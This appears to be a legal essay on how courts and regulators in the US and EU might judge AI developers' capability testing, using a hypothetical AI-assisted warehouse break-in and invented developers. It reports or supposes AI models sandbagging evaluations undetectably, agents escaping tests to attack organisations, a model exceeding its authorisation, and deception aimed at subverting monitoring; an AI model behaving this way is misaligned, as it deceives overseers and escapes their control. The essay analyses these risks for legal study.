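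Weil argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that standard testing will usually protect a developer from liability. Before OpenAI released GPT-5, Weil predicted that if the company did all the standard fine-tuning, red-teaming and evaluations, a court would be unlikely to hold it liable when somebody jailbroke the model to run a huge internet scam. The same would probably hold even if its engineers knew the safeguards were weak. Courts tend to examine breach narrowly. After a road accident, they ask whether the driver was speeding or texting, but not whether the trip was worth the risk to other people. Weil expects them similarly to ask whether a developer took the usual precautions, but not whether anyone should release a model that nobody fully understands. Weil sees this as a reason to adopt strict liability.

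Hand's ruling allows a court to find an industry's usual tests inadequate, but Weil predicts that courts will seldom do so. A plaintiff who says that the whole industry is reckless will probably lose, but one who can name a cheap precaution that some competitors already take has a much better chance. Weil's prediction is less convincing for elicitation than for safeguards in general, because elicitation methods change so quickly that a test can be standard when a developer plans it and out of date by the time the model is released.

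Choi suggests that courts could instead judge AI developers as they judge doctors, by asking only whether they departed from an established professional practice. A developer that followed any recognised school of thought would then be safe from liability, even if most experts preferred another. Choi suggests this because the methods are still changing and the field has not agreed on how to measure risk. Experts would have to testify about the customs, which would make those customs more public, and developers would still be liable for practices that are obviously unacceptable. But only a handful of companies build the most capable models, so they would largely set the standard by which courts judged them, a power Hand refused to give the towing companies.

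### Putting numbers on the extra work

When custom doesn't settle the question, a court can return to Hand's formula from the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947). Suppose a developer plans a basic test that has a 40% chance of finding a dangerous ability if the model has it. Spending another $2 million on elicitation would raise that chance to 80%. The developer thinks there is a 25% chance that the model has the ability, and finding it would avert $40 million of expected harm. The expected benefit of the extra work is:

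0.25 × (0.80 − 0.40) × $40 million = $4 million

The benefit is twice the cost, so leaving out the work looks negligent.

A clean result on the basic test doesn't excuse the developer from doing the extra work, although it lowers the chance that the model has the ability from 25% to about 17%. The extra work would find two-thirds of the abilities that the basic test missed, so its expected benefit is now about $4.4 million. This is slightly more than before the basic test, because the clean result rules out the cases in which that test would have been enough.

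The weakness of the calculation is its inputs, all of which the two sides would dispute. The third column shows how far each would have to move, with the others unchanged, before the benefit no longer exceeded the cost:

| Input | Assumed value | Break-even value | What the sides would argue about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the model has the ability | 25% | 12.5% | Whether similar models had it, and how quickly models were improving |
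| Increase in the chance of finding it | 40 points | 20 points | Whether results from other models apply to this one |
| Harm averted by finding it | $40 million | $20 million | Whether attackers would have switched to another model |
| Cost of the extra work | $2 million | $4 million | Whether to include the cost of a later release |

Moderate changes to several inputs at once can reverse the result. If the developer's expert estimates 15%, 30 points and $30 million, the benefit falls to $1.35 million, and the developer was right not to spend the money. If the owner's expert estimates 35%, 50 points and $60 million, the benefit rises to $10.5 million. Neither set of figures is absurd, so documents showing what the developer believed before release may matter more than either expert's estimates.

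The cost of extra elicitation is easier to investigate, but not always easy to define. A typical run by GPT-6.2 Astra on AISI's hardest network cost $168, so $2 million would pay for nearly 12,000 runs. If extra elicitation does cost $2 million, most of the money probably goes to staff. Delaying a release could cost far more. A developer that makes $1 million a day from a new model would lose $30 million by waiting a month, many times the expected benefit. But some of that money would go to competitors, so a court might reasonably refuse to count all of it.

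A developer may also stop when further testing would cost more than its expected benefit. If another $2 million would raise the chance of finding the ability only from 80% to 85%, the expected benefit is $500,000, and a reasonable developer could decline. *Carroll Towing* concerned a barge that sank after its attendant had been away for twenty-one hours. The Second Circuit thought he should have been aboard during working hours in a busy wartime harbour, but accepted that he must be free to go ashore at times. It also observed that the danger varied with the time and place and was greater when a storm threatened. For a developer, the equivalent of a storm might be giving the model a command line, or learning that a rival's similar model had just broken into a difficult network.

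### Would a better test have changed the outcome?

Besides proving that the developer should have tested more, the owner must prove that more testing would probably have saved the vaccines. Choi expects this second point to be hard to prove when a developer argues that extra safety measures would not have prevented the injury.

The owner has to show that the better test would have found the ability, that the developer would have acted on the result, and that this would have stopped the customer. By the time of the trial, the break-in has proved that the model had the ability, so the 25% in the earlier calculation no longer matters. The extra work would have had a two-thirds chance of finding the ability that the basic test missed. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the developer would then have added safeguards, and an 80% chance that those safeguards would have stopped this customer, who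 might instead have got round them or switched to another model. The chance that better testing would have saved the vaccines is 0.67 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 48%.

That is just short of the "more likely than not" standard the owner must meet, even though the developer was careless by a factor of two. The owner might well win in practice, because jurors rarely multiply probabilities and each step on its own looks more likely than not. The figures still show why the owner's lawyer must prove more than that the test was poor.

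*The T.J. Hooper* illustrates good evidence of causation. Four other tows had taken shelter that afternoon after the morning forecast, which predicted only stronger wind. The evening forecast was worse, and the master of one of the two tugs testified that he would have taken shelter if he had heard a report like it. The Second Circuit remarked that courts seldom have such good evidence of what impartial experts would have done. In an AI case, the owner could look for other developers that had delayed or restricted a model after a similar score, or for a published policy in which the developer had promised to do so.

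A developer could argue that it would have released the model whatever further testing had shown. This argument would be embarrassing, and a court would probably reject it, because the proper comparison is with a developer that tests carefully and responds carefully to the results.

Borel had an easier task than the warehouse owner. Once the jury accepted that he would have avoided the danger if warned, the missing warning was enough. A warning would not have saved the vaccines, because the warehouse owner never read the system card and the customer would have been glad to learn that the model was good at hacking. The owner therefore has to show that the developer would have changed the model, its safeguards or who could use it.

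Better testing may also prevent only part of the harm. In *Carroll Towing*, the attendant could not have stopped the barge from breaking loose and hitting a tanker, but he could have called for help before it sank. His employer therefore recovered in full for the collision but bore part of the loss from the sinking. If better testing would have led the developer to install an alarm that stopped the customer after two hours, the developer would be responsible only for the vaccines still usable at that point.

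Ramakrishnan proposes to make some of these cases easier to bring by letting a jury infer from a model's clear malfunction that the developer was careless, without expert testimony about the developer's tests. In a stronger version, the developer would have to prove that it had been careful. The proposal would suit a case in which an agent attacks a stranger unprompted. It would help the warehouse owner less, because the model did what its user asked, and it would leave the owner's problem with causation largely unsolved.

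### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

European claimants will soon be able to seek compensation without proving that a developer was careless. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, applies to products that reach the market or enter service from 9 December 2026. It defines software as a product, while American state courts have not clearly settled whether software is one. Member states have to write the rules into national law by then, and some are late. Austria's government had not yet put its bill before parliament five days before the deadline, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026).

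The warehouse owner could not use the directive if it is a company, because only natural persons can claim. The directive also excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes. A patient who fell ill after a clinic unknowingly gave them a spoiled vaccine could claim, and so could someone whose home computer an AI agent had wrecked. A company that sells another firm's model under its own brand counts as a manufacturer. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes that such a company would be liable without fault for injuries to people, but not for money that its agent lost. Businesses can still sue under national negligence law.

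The claimant must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Foreseeability matters here because the court must consider how people could reasonably be expected to use the product, including which other products they would connect to it. A developer that tested its model only in a chat window could not ignore customers who would obviously connect it to tools. However, a powerful model isn't necessarily defective just because a criminal can use it, and courts have yet to decide how much resistance to misuse the public is entitled to expect. If a defect in the model helped cause the damage, the customer's crime does not reduce the developer's liability to the victim.

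Several rules help claimants who can't see inside the developer's systems:

- Once a claimant has shown that the claim is plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence. It can also require the developer to present the evidence in a form that is easy to understand, and take steps to protect trade secrets.
- If the developer doesn't disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective. It does the same if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage.
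- If the product was defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court presumes that one caused the other.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely.

The developer can rebut all these presumptions. The disclosure rule covers only evidence that the developer has, so it can lead to a presumption against a developer that hides a damaging test log, but not against one that never ran the test. In the second case, the claimant would have to rely on the rule about excessive difficulty, and would probably need an expert to test the model.

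A developer can escape liability by proving that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. In *Commission v United Kingdom* (1997), the European Court of Justice interpreted a similar defence in the previous directive. The relevant knowledge includes the most advanced knowledge in any industry, but it must have been accessible when the product went on the market. What the particular producer actually knew is irrelevant, according to the judgment as quoted by Mondaq.

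This is much stricter than industry custom. A developer could not plead, for example, that every competitor had overlooked a method that AISI had published, or that the idea of looking for scores below chance came from psychologists studying faked memory loss. But if a rival had found a better method and kept it secret, the knowledge would not have been accessible. The court's adviser in the case, the Advocate General, illustrated accessibility by contrasting American research in an international English-language journal with research by an academic in Manchuria, published in Chinese in a local journal. Much important AI research now comes from China, and software can translate a paper in seconds, so a court today might expect a developer to know about both.

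Under the new directive, the defence also takes account of what becomes known after release, for as long as the developer still controls the product, which includes being able to update it. A company that runs a model on its own servers therefore can't rely indefinitely on the scientific knowledge available at launch. Member states can also withhold the defence in some circumstances.

The directive may not cover an agent that escapes while its developer is testing it, because a company isn't liable for a product it has neither marketed nor put into service. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier, but later withdrew it. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes how recent incidents, including some during testing, have renewed the argument over who should pay. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability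 rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that members of the European Parliament are split over whether to bring such rules back.

### Three developers with clean results

Suppose three invented companies, Arden, Bexley and Corrin, each release a model in mid-December 2026. Each model solved three of the forty exercises in its developer's tests but could have solved twenty-five. Customers use each model to shut off the cooling at one warehouse in the United States and another in the EU. The owner of the American warehouse sues for negligence, and a European patient who caught measles after receiving a spoiled vaccine sues under the directive.

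Arden tested its model in a chat window without tools. METR had listed a command line among the minimum requirements in 2024, and adding one would have cost very little. Arden would therefore probably lose on breach under either custom or Hand's formula. The model's low score would not protect Arden, because a reasonable developer would have known that such a test could not support Arden's conclusion. The American owner's case on causation is also fairly strong, since the customer succeeded with the kind of set-up that Arden had left out. In Europe, Arden could not claim that the ability was undiscoverable when ordinary methods would have revealed it.

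Like most of its competitors, Bexley gave its model a command line and ten attempts at each exercise, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Bexley would win under the standard for doctors that Choi suggests, because it followed custom, but it might not win under *The T.J. Hooper*. AISI had published its results on larger token budgets nine months earlier, and a test with 50 million tokens would have cost Bexley only about $2,000. If Bexley's own scores were still rising when the tokens ran out, the owner has a good case. The case would be much weaker if Bexley had released the model in January 2026, before AISI's report. The European patient would still have to prove a defect, but Bexley's compliance with custom would not establish the defence, because a published method could have exposed the ability.

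Corrin did everything experts recommended. It allowed 50 million tokens, had a second AI model check the first one's reasoning for signs of deliberate failure, and fine-tuned a copy on correct solutions. The score stayed at three because the model was sandbagging in a way that no known method could detect or undo. Corrin's testing was not negligent, and even if it had been, the American owner could not show that a better test would have found the ability.

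Corrin could still be negligent in how it responded to the clean result. Experts in 2026 knew that no test could rule out sandbagging. On the earlier figures, if a test has an 80% chance of finding the ability when the model has it, a clean result still leaves about a 6% chance that the ability is there. The expected loss is then $2.5 million. If monitoring customers would cost $1 million and prevent half of that loss, Corrin should have paid for the monitoring. Corrin would gain little by arguing that the model had deceived it. Choi is not persuaded by the argument that an AI model is an independent actor that breaks the chain of causation, and California's 2025 statute bars that argument.

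In Europe, Corrin has the best claim to the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect, although it would need detailed records to prove it. But a court might hold that the defence doesn't cover a known risk. In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), an English judge applied the old directive to claims by patients who had caught hepatitis C from blood transfusions. Doctors knew that some blood carried the infection, but at first they had no test to show which. The judge rejected the defence because the producers knew about the risk, even though they could not detect the infection in a particular bag. That decision doesn't bind EU courts, and one infected bag among many is different from a flaw in a model that every customer uses. Still, a patient suing Corrin could argue that it knew models might sandbag and sold one anyway. Corrin might also lose the defence over time. If researchers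 published a method in February that could expose the ability, and Corrin still ran the model on its own servers, it probably could not rely on the defence for an attack in June.

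## What elicitation do AI statutes and codes require?

Arden, Bexley and Corrin would find out whether their testing was good enough only after somebody sued them. A legislature can instead tell developers before release what testing it expects. The EU has set out its expectations in some detail, while California and New York mostly require large developers to publish what they do.

### The AI Act's duty to evaluate

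The EU's AI Act applies its strictest testing duties to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Developers must evaluate these models with standardised protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art", according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*. They must also carry out and document adversarial testing. The European Commission's *Recital 114*, part of the Act's preamble, adds that developers should evaluate a model particularly before it first goes on the market.

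A risk is systemic if it is specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread widely through the businesses that build on the model. The impact can come from the model's reach, or from "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. According to a European Commission Q&A page, the Act presumes that a model has capabilities at this level if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

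Unlike a court in a negligence case, a developer under the AI Act has to ask before release which harms are foreseeable, because the answer helps determine what it must test for. This could become circular, since a developer that had never tested its model for hacking might say it had no reason to foresee a cyberattack, and therefore no duty to test for one.

### The Code of Practice

The EU's 2025 *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* largely prevents that argument. Its safety and security chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, requires every signatory to examine four risks, whatever it expects of its own model: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Cyber offence means large-scale, sophisticated attacks, so a single break-in at a warehouse probably wouldn't qualify. But a developer that tested properly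 for large attacks would very likely discover that its model could carry out a small one.

The Code also defines several terms that the Act leaves open:

| Term | Meaning in the Code | Consequence for a signatory |
|---|---|---|
| Model elicitation | Technical work to enhance a model systematically, so that testers can measure the full range of what it can likely attain | It must draw out propensities as well as capabilities |
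| Best practice | The methods that developers of these models accept as the best at the time | Custom among a few companies counts for something |
| State of the art | The forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond best practice | It can fall short even if it tests as thoroughly as its competitors |
| Deception | Behaviour that systematically gives others false beliefs, including underperforming on a recognised test | It must take sandbagging into account |

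Under the elicitation standard in Appendix 3.2, signatories must use at least state-of-the-art techniques to minimise the risks of underelicitation and of deception during tests. Examples include fine-tuning, prompt engineering, and adjusting the model's scaffolding, tools and allowed computation.

The appendix also says that signatories must, at a minimum, match the elicitation abilities of the people likely to misuse the model and the way they expect customers to use it. Expected use includes any set-up that customers already use with similar models, if the developer knows about it and can't rule out the same use of its own model. Arden's test in a chat window would clearly fail the second requirement. Bexley would struggle to call its limit of 2.5 million tokens state of the art nine months after AISI's results. Corrin would probably meet the standard, because the Code asks signatories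 only to minimise the risk of sandbagging.

The first requirement is harder to apply because each developer writes the scenarios that determine which misusers are relevant. In its rules on model theft, the Code describes one type of attacker precisely, as about ten experienced professionals working for several months with up to €1 million. It gives no such figures for the attackers a red team should imitate. A developer that considers only lone amateurs can therefore meet the requirement with much less work than one that considers a criminal gang, and the Commission would have to dispute the developer's choice of scenario.

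Under the Code, evaluators should also have access to a helpful-only model if one exists, enough computation for long runs and reruns, and engineers to fix bugs or refusals that artificially lower the score. The Code gives at least 20 business days as an appropriate period for most risks and methods. The Raines allege that OpenAI squeezed its evaluation of GPT-4o into one week in 2024. The Code did not exist then, so it is poor evidence of what a careful developer would have done.

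Signatories must also allow a safety margin for underelicitation when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The Code doesn't specify how large the margin should be. That is sensible given how much elicitation gaps vary between subjects, but it lets a developer choose a very small margin and defend it.

### What signing does

The AI Act binds developers whether or not they sign the Code. Under Article 55(2), which DATUREX reproduces, they may rely on an approved code to demonstrate compliance until the EU publishes a harmonised technical standard. Developers that follow neither a code nor a standard must show the Commission that they comply by "alternative adequate means". The Commission focuses on whether signatories follow the Code, which makes enforcement more predictable for them, but following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

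Google, Microsoft and OpenAI are among the Code's signatories, and xAI has signed the safety and security chapter, according to a Commission list that AI for Less Suffering quotes. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign. GovAI's *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* predicts that the Code will also be a benchmark for companies that haven't signed it. A non-signatory such as Meta could use different elicitation methods, but it would have to explain why they were good enough.

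Before putting a model on the market, a signatory sends the Commission's AI Office a report that explains how it elicited the model and includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The signatory must update the report if, for example, evaluation methods improve so much that its earlier tests look unreliable. AISI's results on token budgets could well have triggered an update for a model whose developer had tested it with a small budget.

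Two of the records that signatories keep bear directly on foresight. Signatories must estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached. They must also describe the reasonably foreseeable conditions in which their reasons for considering a model safe would no longer hold. If a developer wrote in March that it expected to have a model much better at hacking by autumn, it could hardly claim in November that the model had surprised it.

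Signatories must keep detailed descriptions of their evaluations for at least ten years after the model goes on the market, and documents about serious incidents for at least five. They publish summaries only where needed to assess or reduce the risk, and the AI Office must keep trade secrets confidential. In an American lawsuit, however, the owner could request the developer's copies in discovery.

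### The Commission's powers since August 2026

The duties of general-purpose model developers took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them with fines until 2 August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to bring older models into compliance. The Commission can demand documents and access to a model. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* says it can also fine a developer that breaks the rules "intentionally or negligently", up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

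The first case may concern the agents that escaped from tests in the summer of 2026. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information in October and could open formal investigations in December or January. OpenAI's models had breached Hugging Face, and Anthropic's Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

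The AI Act exempts research, and lawyers disagree about whether the exemption covers these incidents. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Act requires developers to test models before release, but this testing closely resembles research. If the exemption covered all such testing, the Commission could penalise a developer for testing a model too little but not for letting it escape during a test.

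### California and New York

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of these things:

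- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The warehouse attack meets neither part of this definition, because the loss was a few million dollars and a customer was directing the model. SB 53 could still have applied to the developer's testing before release, because a model that can break into a warehouse may be able to do something much worse.

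SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework that describes how it decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities and what it does about them. With each new model, the developer must also publish summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part, which it can do in a system card. SB 53 doesn't set a minimum budget for elicitation, require tools or fine-tuning, or require developers to match the effort of likely attackers. Arden could therefore comply by following a weak framework and accurately reporting that it had tested its model only in a chat window.

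New York took a longer route to a similar law. The RAISE Act its legislature passed in June 2025 covered "critical harm", which TechRepublic's *RAISE Act* describes as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in property damage. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, that harm had to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. This test is narrower than foreseeability, since a harm with a 2% chance may be foreseeable but is not probable.

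The June bill also required a protocol describing how the developer tested whether people could modify the model, run it with more computing power or combine it with other software in ways that made it more dangerous. This requirement was the closest New York came to an elicitation standard, and the legislature later dropped it. Governor Hochul had complained that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed amendments in March 2026 that replaced most of the text with California's.

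The final text of the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) uses California's definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word. It requires a developer's framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject, which is slightly stronger than California's requirement. New York's Department of Financial Services can also add reporting requirements by regulation, so it could eventually require developers to disclose their token budgets or scaffolding.

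| | EU: AI Act and Code | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force, with fines since August | In force since January | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Role of foreseeability | Helps define systemic risk | Helps define catastrophic risk | Same as California |
| Elicitation standard | State of the art, under the Code | None | None |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days | 72 hours |
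| Maximum penalty | 3% of turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

Both states' statutes use the word "elicit" only in defining the incidents that developers must report. One such incident is a model using deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The definition excludes deception during evaluations designed to elicit it. A hacking test isn't designed to elicit deception, so a developer that caught its model sandbagging on one might have to report it, depending on whether a court would treat a capability test as a form of control or monitoring.

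Both laws also prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. If the warehouse developer had published the score of three and left out the red team's twenty-five, it might have had more trouble with this prohibition than with the disclosure rules.

### Federal proposals and a model bill

Congress has considered overriding state AI laws and creating federal liability. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That September, Senators Durbin and Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would treat AI systems as products and let injured people sue developers under federal law. Senator Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, would shield developers from some lawsuits over professionals' use of AI if the developers published specified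 information about their models.

On 11 December 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order can't repeal a state law, and New York finished amending the RAISE Act three months later. But a court could still strike down all or part of the Act, and Congress could override it.

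The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, has drafted a bill for state legislatures. *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (Tsalidis) would classify the most capable AI models as products and their developers as manufacturers. A court deciding whether a model was defective would consider, among other things, whether the developer's testing before release was reasonable in "scope, rigor, and independence". This would include capability evaluations, red-teaming by people with enough time and access, and new tests after any material improvement to the model. The bill has no detailed elicitation standard like Appendix 3.2, but Arden would find its own test hard to defend under it.

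Tsalidis would also require developers to keep test records for at least six years. If a developer failed to produce them, the court could infer that the records would have hurt its case. Unlike the disclosure rule in the EU's new Product Liability Directive, this might also apply to a developer that never ran a test, since the bill requires records "sufficient to establish" what testing the developer did. The warehouse developer probably couldn't avoid responsibility by pointing to the customer's scaffolding. To avoid responsibility for a customer's substantial alteration, a developer would have to prove that the alteration caused the harm and that the developer could not reasonably have foreseen its effect on the model.

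### When breaking a rule proves negligence

Neither California nor New York lets an injured person sue for a breach of its disclosure rules. In California, only the state attorney general can seek penalties. New York's attorney general can seek the larger penalties, and its Department of Financial Services can charge a developer $1,000 a day for failing to file a required disclosure statement or to correct false information in it. But both laws preserve existing rights to sue, and in an ordinary negligence case a plaintiff can often use the defendant's breach of a statute as evidence.

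In *Martin v. Herzog* (1920), a man drove a buggy at night without the lights that a New York statute required, and a car hit it. Judge Cardozo held that breaking the statute without an excuse was negligence in itself, not merely evidence of it, but that it mattered only if the missing lights had contributed to the collision. California law instead presumes that a person who broke a statute was careless, but lets them rebut that presumption by showing that they did what a reasonable person who wanted to obey the law would have done.

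The statute must also aim to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. In the English case *Gorris v. Scott* (1874), a shipowner had failed to put the plaintiff's sheep in pens, and a storm washed them overboard. The law required pens only to stop disease from spreading between animals, so the plaintiff lost. The warehouse developer would likewise argue that SB 53 aims to prevent catastrophes, not the loss of a few million dollars' worth of vaccines. The owner would also have to prove causation. If the breach was a failure to publish a summary online, the owner would have to explain how publishing it could have prevented the attack when neither the owner nor the customer would have read it.

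A developer's failure to follow its own framework is more useful to the owner. Suppose the framework says that the company tests hacking ability with a command line and 50 million tokens per attempt, and that it won't release, without extra safeguards, a model that solves more than twenty exercises. But the safety team used a chat window. Under SB 53, California could seek up to $1 million for that failure. The owner couldn't collect that money but could show the framework to the jury.

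In *Dillenbeck v. City of Los Angeles* (1968), a case about a collision with a police car, the California Supreme Court allowed the jury to consider the police department's own safety rules. An organisation's rules are evidence of which precautions it considered practical, but they don't settle what reasonable care requires, because it may choose to be more careful than the law demands. Still, the warehouse developer could hardly claim that it had never heard of testing with tools or that such tests cost too much.

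The framework would also help the owner prove causation. The earlier figures gave about a 48% chance that better testing would have saved the vaccines, assuming a 90% chance that the developer would have acted on a high score. If the promise in the framework persuades the jury that the developer would certainly have acted, the chance rises to 0.67 × 0.8, or about 54%, just enough for the owner to win. A developer could try to avoid this by weakening its framework before a release, but both states would require it to publish the change and a justification within 30 days.

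The Code of Practice could have a similar effect. A signatory that ignored Appendix 3.2 would have told a regulator that it would use state-of-the-art elicitation and then not done it. An American court might admit this as evidence. But it shouldn't treat every departure from the Code as negligence, because the Code's standard goes beyond best practice, which is more than reasonable care requires on Choi's view. In Europe, the directive's presumption applies only to breaches of mandatory safety rules, and the Code is voluntary. So the patient would have to prove a breach of the AI Act itself and persuade the court that Article 55 was meant to prevent that kind of injury.

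### Why compliance may not protect a developer

American courts generally treat a statute as a minimum. A defendant can offer its compliance as evidence of care, but the jury may decide that a reasonable person would have done more, as when someone drives at the speed limit on an icy road. This applies especially to SB 53 and the RAISE Act, because neither specifies how thorough a test must be. Arden's compliance would show that it had published what the law required, but very little about whether its test was good.

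Approval by a federal regulator may not be enough either. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), a musician lost part of her arm after a clinic injected her with an anti-nausea drug. Although the Food and Drug Administration had approved the drug's label, the US Supreme Court let her keep her award against the manufacturer because the company could have strengthened the warning. A year earlier, in *Riegel v. Medtronic*, the Court barred a patient's claims over a burst heart catheter, because Congress had expressly overridden state requirements that differed from federal ones for medical devices, and the agency had rigorously reviewed the catheter before it went on sale.

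If Congress passes a law on AI testing, the warehouse owner's claim could depend on whether the law contains a clause like the one in *Riegel*. Such a clause would be easier to justify if a regulator had examined the developer's elicitation before release. If developers only had to publish a summary of their tests, the same clause could protect Arden even if no one had checked whether its model could use a command line.

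## Does using test results in court discourage testing?

The most damaging evidence against the warehouse developer comes from a test it could have skipped. If the red team had never used a command line, the company's files would contain the score of three but no report of a twenty-five and no overruled objection. A lawyer might well advise another developer to test less thoroughly.

The main objection to using test records in court is that it may discourage testing. A developer that thoroughly elicits its model's capabilities is more likely to find a dangerous one. If it does, its records prove that it knew, which may lead to punitive damages. The records may also help a plaintiff prove causation by showing that the model could do what the attacker did. A developer that never looked has no such records. A developer that cares only about its own costs may therefore test less, record less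 of what it finds, or publish less of what it records.

Ramakrishnan accepts most of this argument. Companies already have commercial reasons to avoid bad news about their products, and the prospect of lawsuits adds to them. A developer can present careful testing as proof of reasonable care, but the plaintiff's lawyers can use the same record against it. Ramakrishnan thinks the problem may be worse for AI than for cars or chemicals, because regulators can penalise the makers of those products for not investigating them. The contrast is fair for the United States, but less so for the EU, where the AI Act requires testing before release. Discouraging testing also matters more for AI because most of the expertise needed to discover its dangers is inside the companies that build it.

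### Immunity for ignorance

The argument that using test results in court discourages testing comes from lawsuits over toxic substances. *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (Wagner, 1997) describes a person who develops cancer decades after exposure to a chemical. To sue, that person needs research showing that the chemical can cause such an illness. The manufacturer is in the best position to do the research, and if it doesn't, probably nobody will. A manufacturer that does no research is therefore hard to sue, which Wagner calls "immunity for ignorance". If it does the research and finds a danger, it gives plaintiffs their evidence. Even excellent testing may not protect it, because only some courts treat such testing as a complete defence, and plaintiffs usually choose where to sue.

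Some invented figures show how this could work for a developer. Suppose there is a 25% chance that a model has a dangerous ability, and $2 million of extra elicitation would be certain to reveal it. If the developer found the ability, it would add safeguards that cut the expected harm from $40 million to $10 million. Test records would raise victims' chance of winning compensation from 20% to 80% and lead to punitive damages that double the award.

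- If the developer doesn't test, it expects to pay 0.25 × $40 million × 0.2 = $2 million.
- If it tests, it expects to pay $2 million + 0.25 × $10 million × 0.8 × 2 = $6 million.

The developer saves $4 million by not testing, although the test would have prevented $7.5 million of expected harm. But testing would cost the developer less if victims had more than a 60% chance of winning without test records. The doubling is also doubtful, since a developer that finds a danger and adds safeguards has hardly disregarded it. Without the doubling, the threshold falls to 40%.

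According to Wagner, the economist Steven Shavell reached a similar conclusion. If courts judge a company only by what it actually knew, information can leave the company worse off, and it may refuse to obtain any, no matter how little it costs. Judging the company also by what it should have known, which lawyers call constructive knowledge, weakens the incentive to avoid information.

### Evidence from chemicals and tobacco

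Wagner reports that no toxicity research was available for more than 80% of the chemicals in commerce. Pierce, in *Causation in Government Regulation and Toxic Torts*, applies the figure only to 48,523 unregulated chemicals. The National Research Council's 1984 report, which both use, also found that the more suspicious chemicals had not received more testing than others.

Wagner then examined 43 chemicals and found that each typically had ten to a thousand times as many patent mentions as toxicity studies. Companies were evidently willing to invest in new uses for these chemicals. But Wagner picked them from a list of chemicals about which little was known, so the sample can't show how common such ignorance was. Some manufacturers may also have tested their chemicals and kept the results private, or skipped the tests simply because they were expensive. Pierce agrees that liability discourages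 testing, but thinks we can't know by how much.

Tobacco companies' documents are more direct evidence that fear of lawsuits affected what companies wanted to keep and write down. In 1969, R.J. Reynolds's research director told its legal department that the company would "promptly remove all such reports from our files" if its defence in lawsuits required it. AP's *Documents indicate tobacco lawyers, researchers consulted* adds that nothing in court on the day it covered suggested that tobacco companies had removed reports. In 1970, according to *Tobacco Lawyers and the Case For Cover-up Reform*, a lawyer warned Brown & Williamson about remarks that seemed to show its staff believed smoking was a health hazard. These documents are weaker evidence that lawsuits discourage testing, because the reports already existed.

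Fear of regulators can have a similar effect. EPA (1991), a notice from the US Environmental Protection Agency, describes complaints that very high penalties discouraged companies from searching their files for old studies they should have reported. The companies stood to gain from lower penalties, but the agency took the problem seriously enough to create a one-time programme to encourage such searches.

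### Have AI developers behaved this way?

Ramakrishnan's case about AI developers rests on their incentives and on the history of other products. The best-known allegation of curtailed testing, in *Raine*, involves a different motive. The Raines say that OpenAI rushed its tests to launch before Google.

Publishing better tests has already given plaintiffs evidence. The Raines, for example, used the GPT-5 system card against OpenAI. The company still published awkward results afterwards, including that GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded its authorisation in 48% of cases. So the fear of lawsuits has not stopped disclosure, though it may have reduced it, since outsiders can't see the tests that a company decided not to run.

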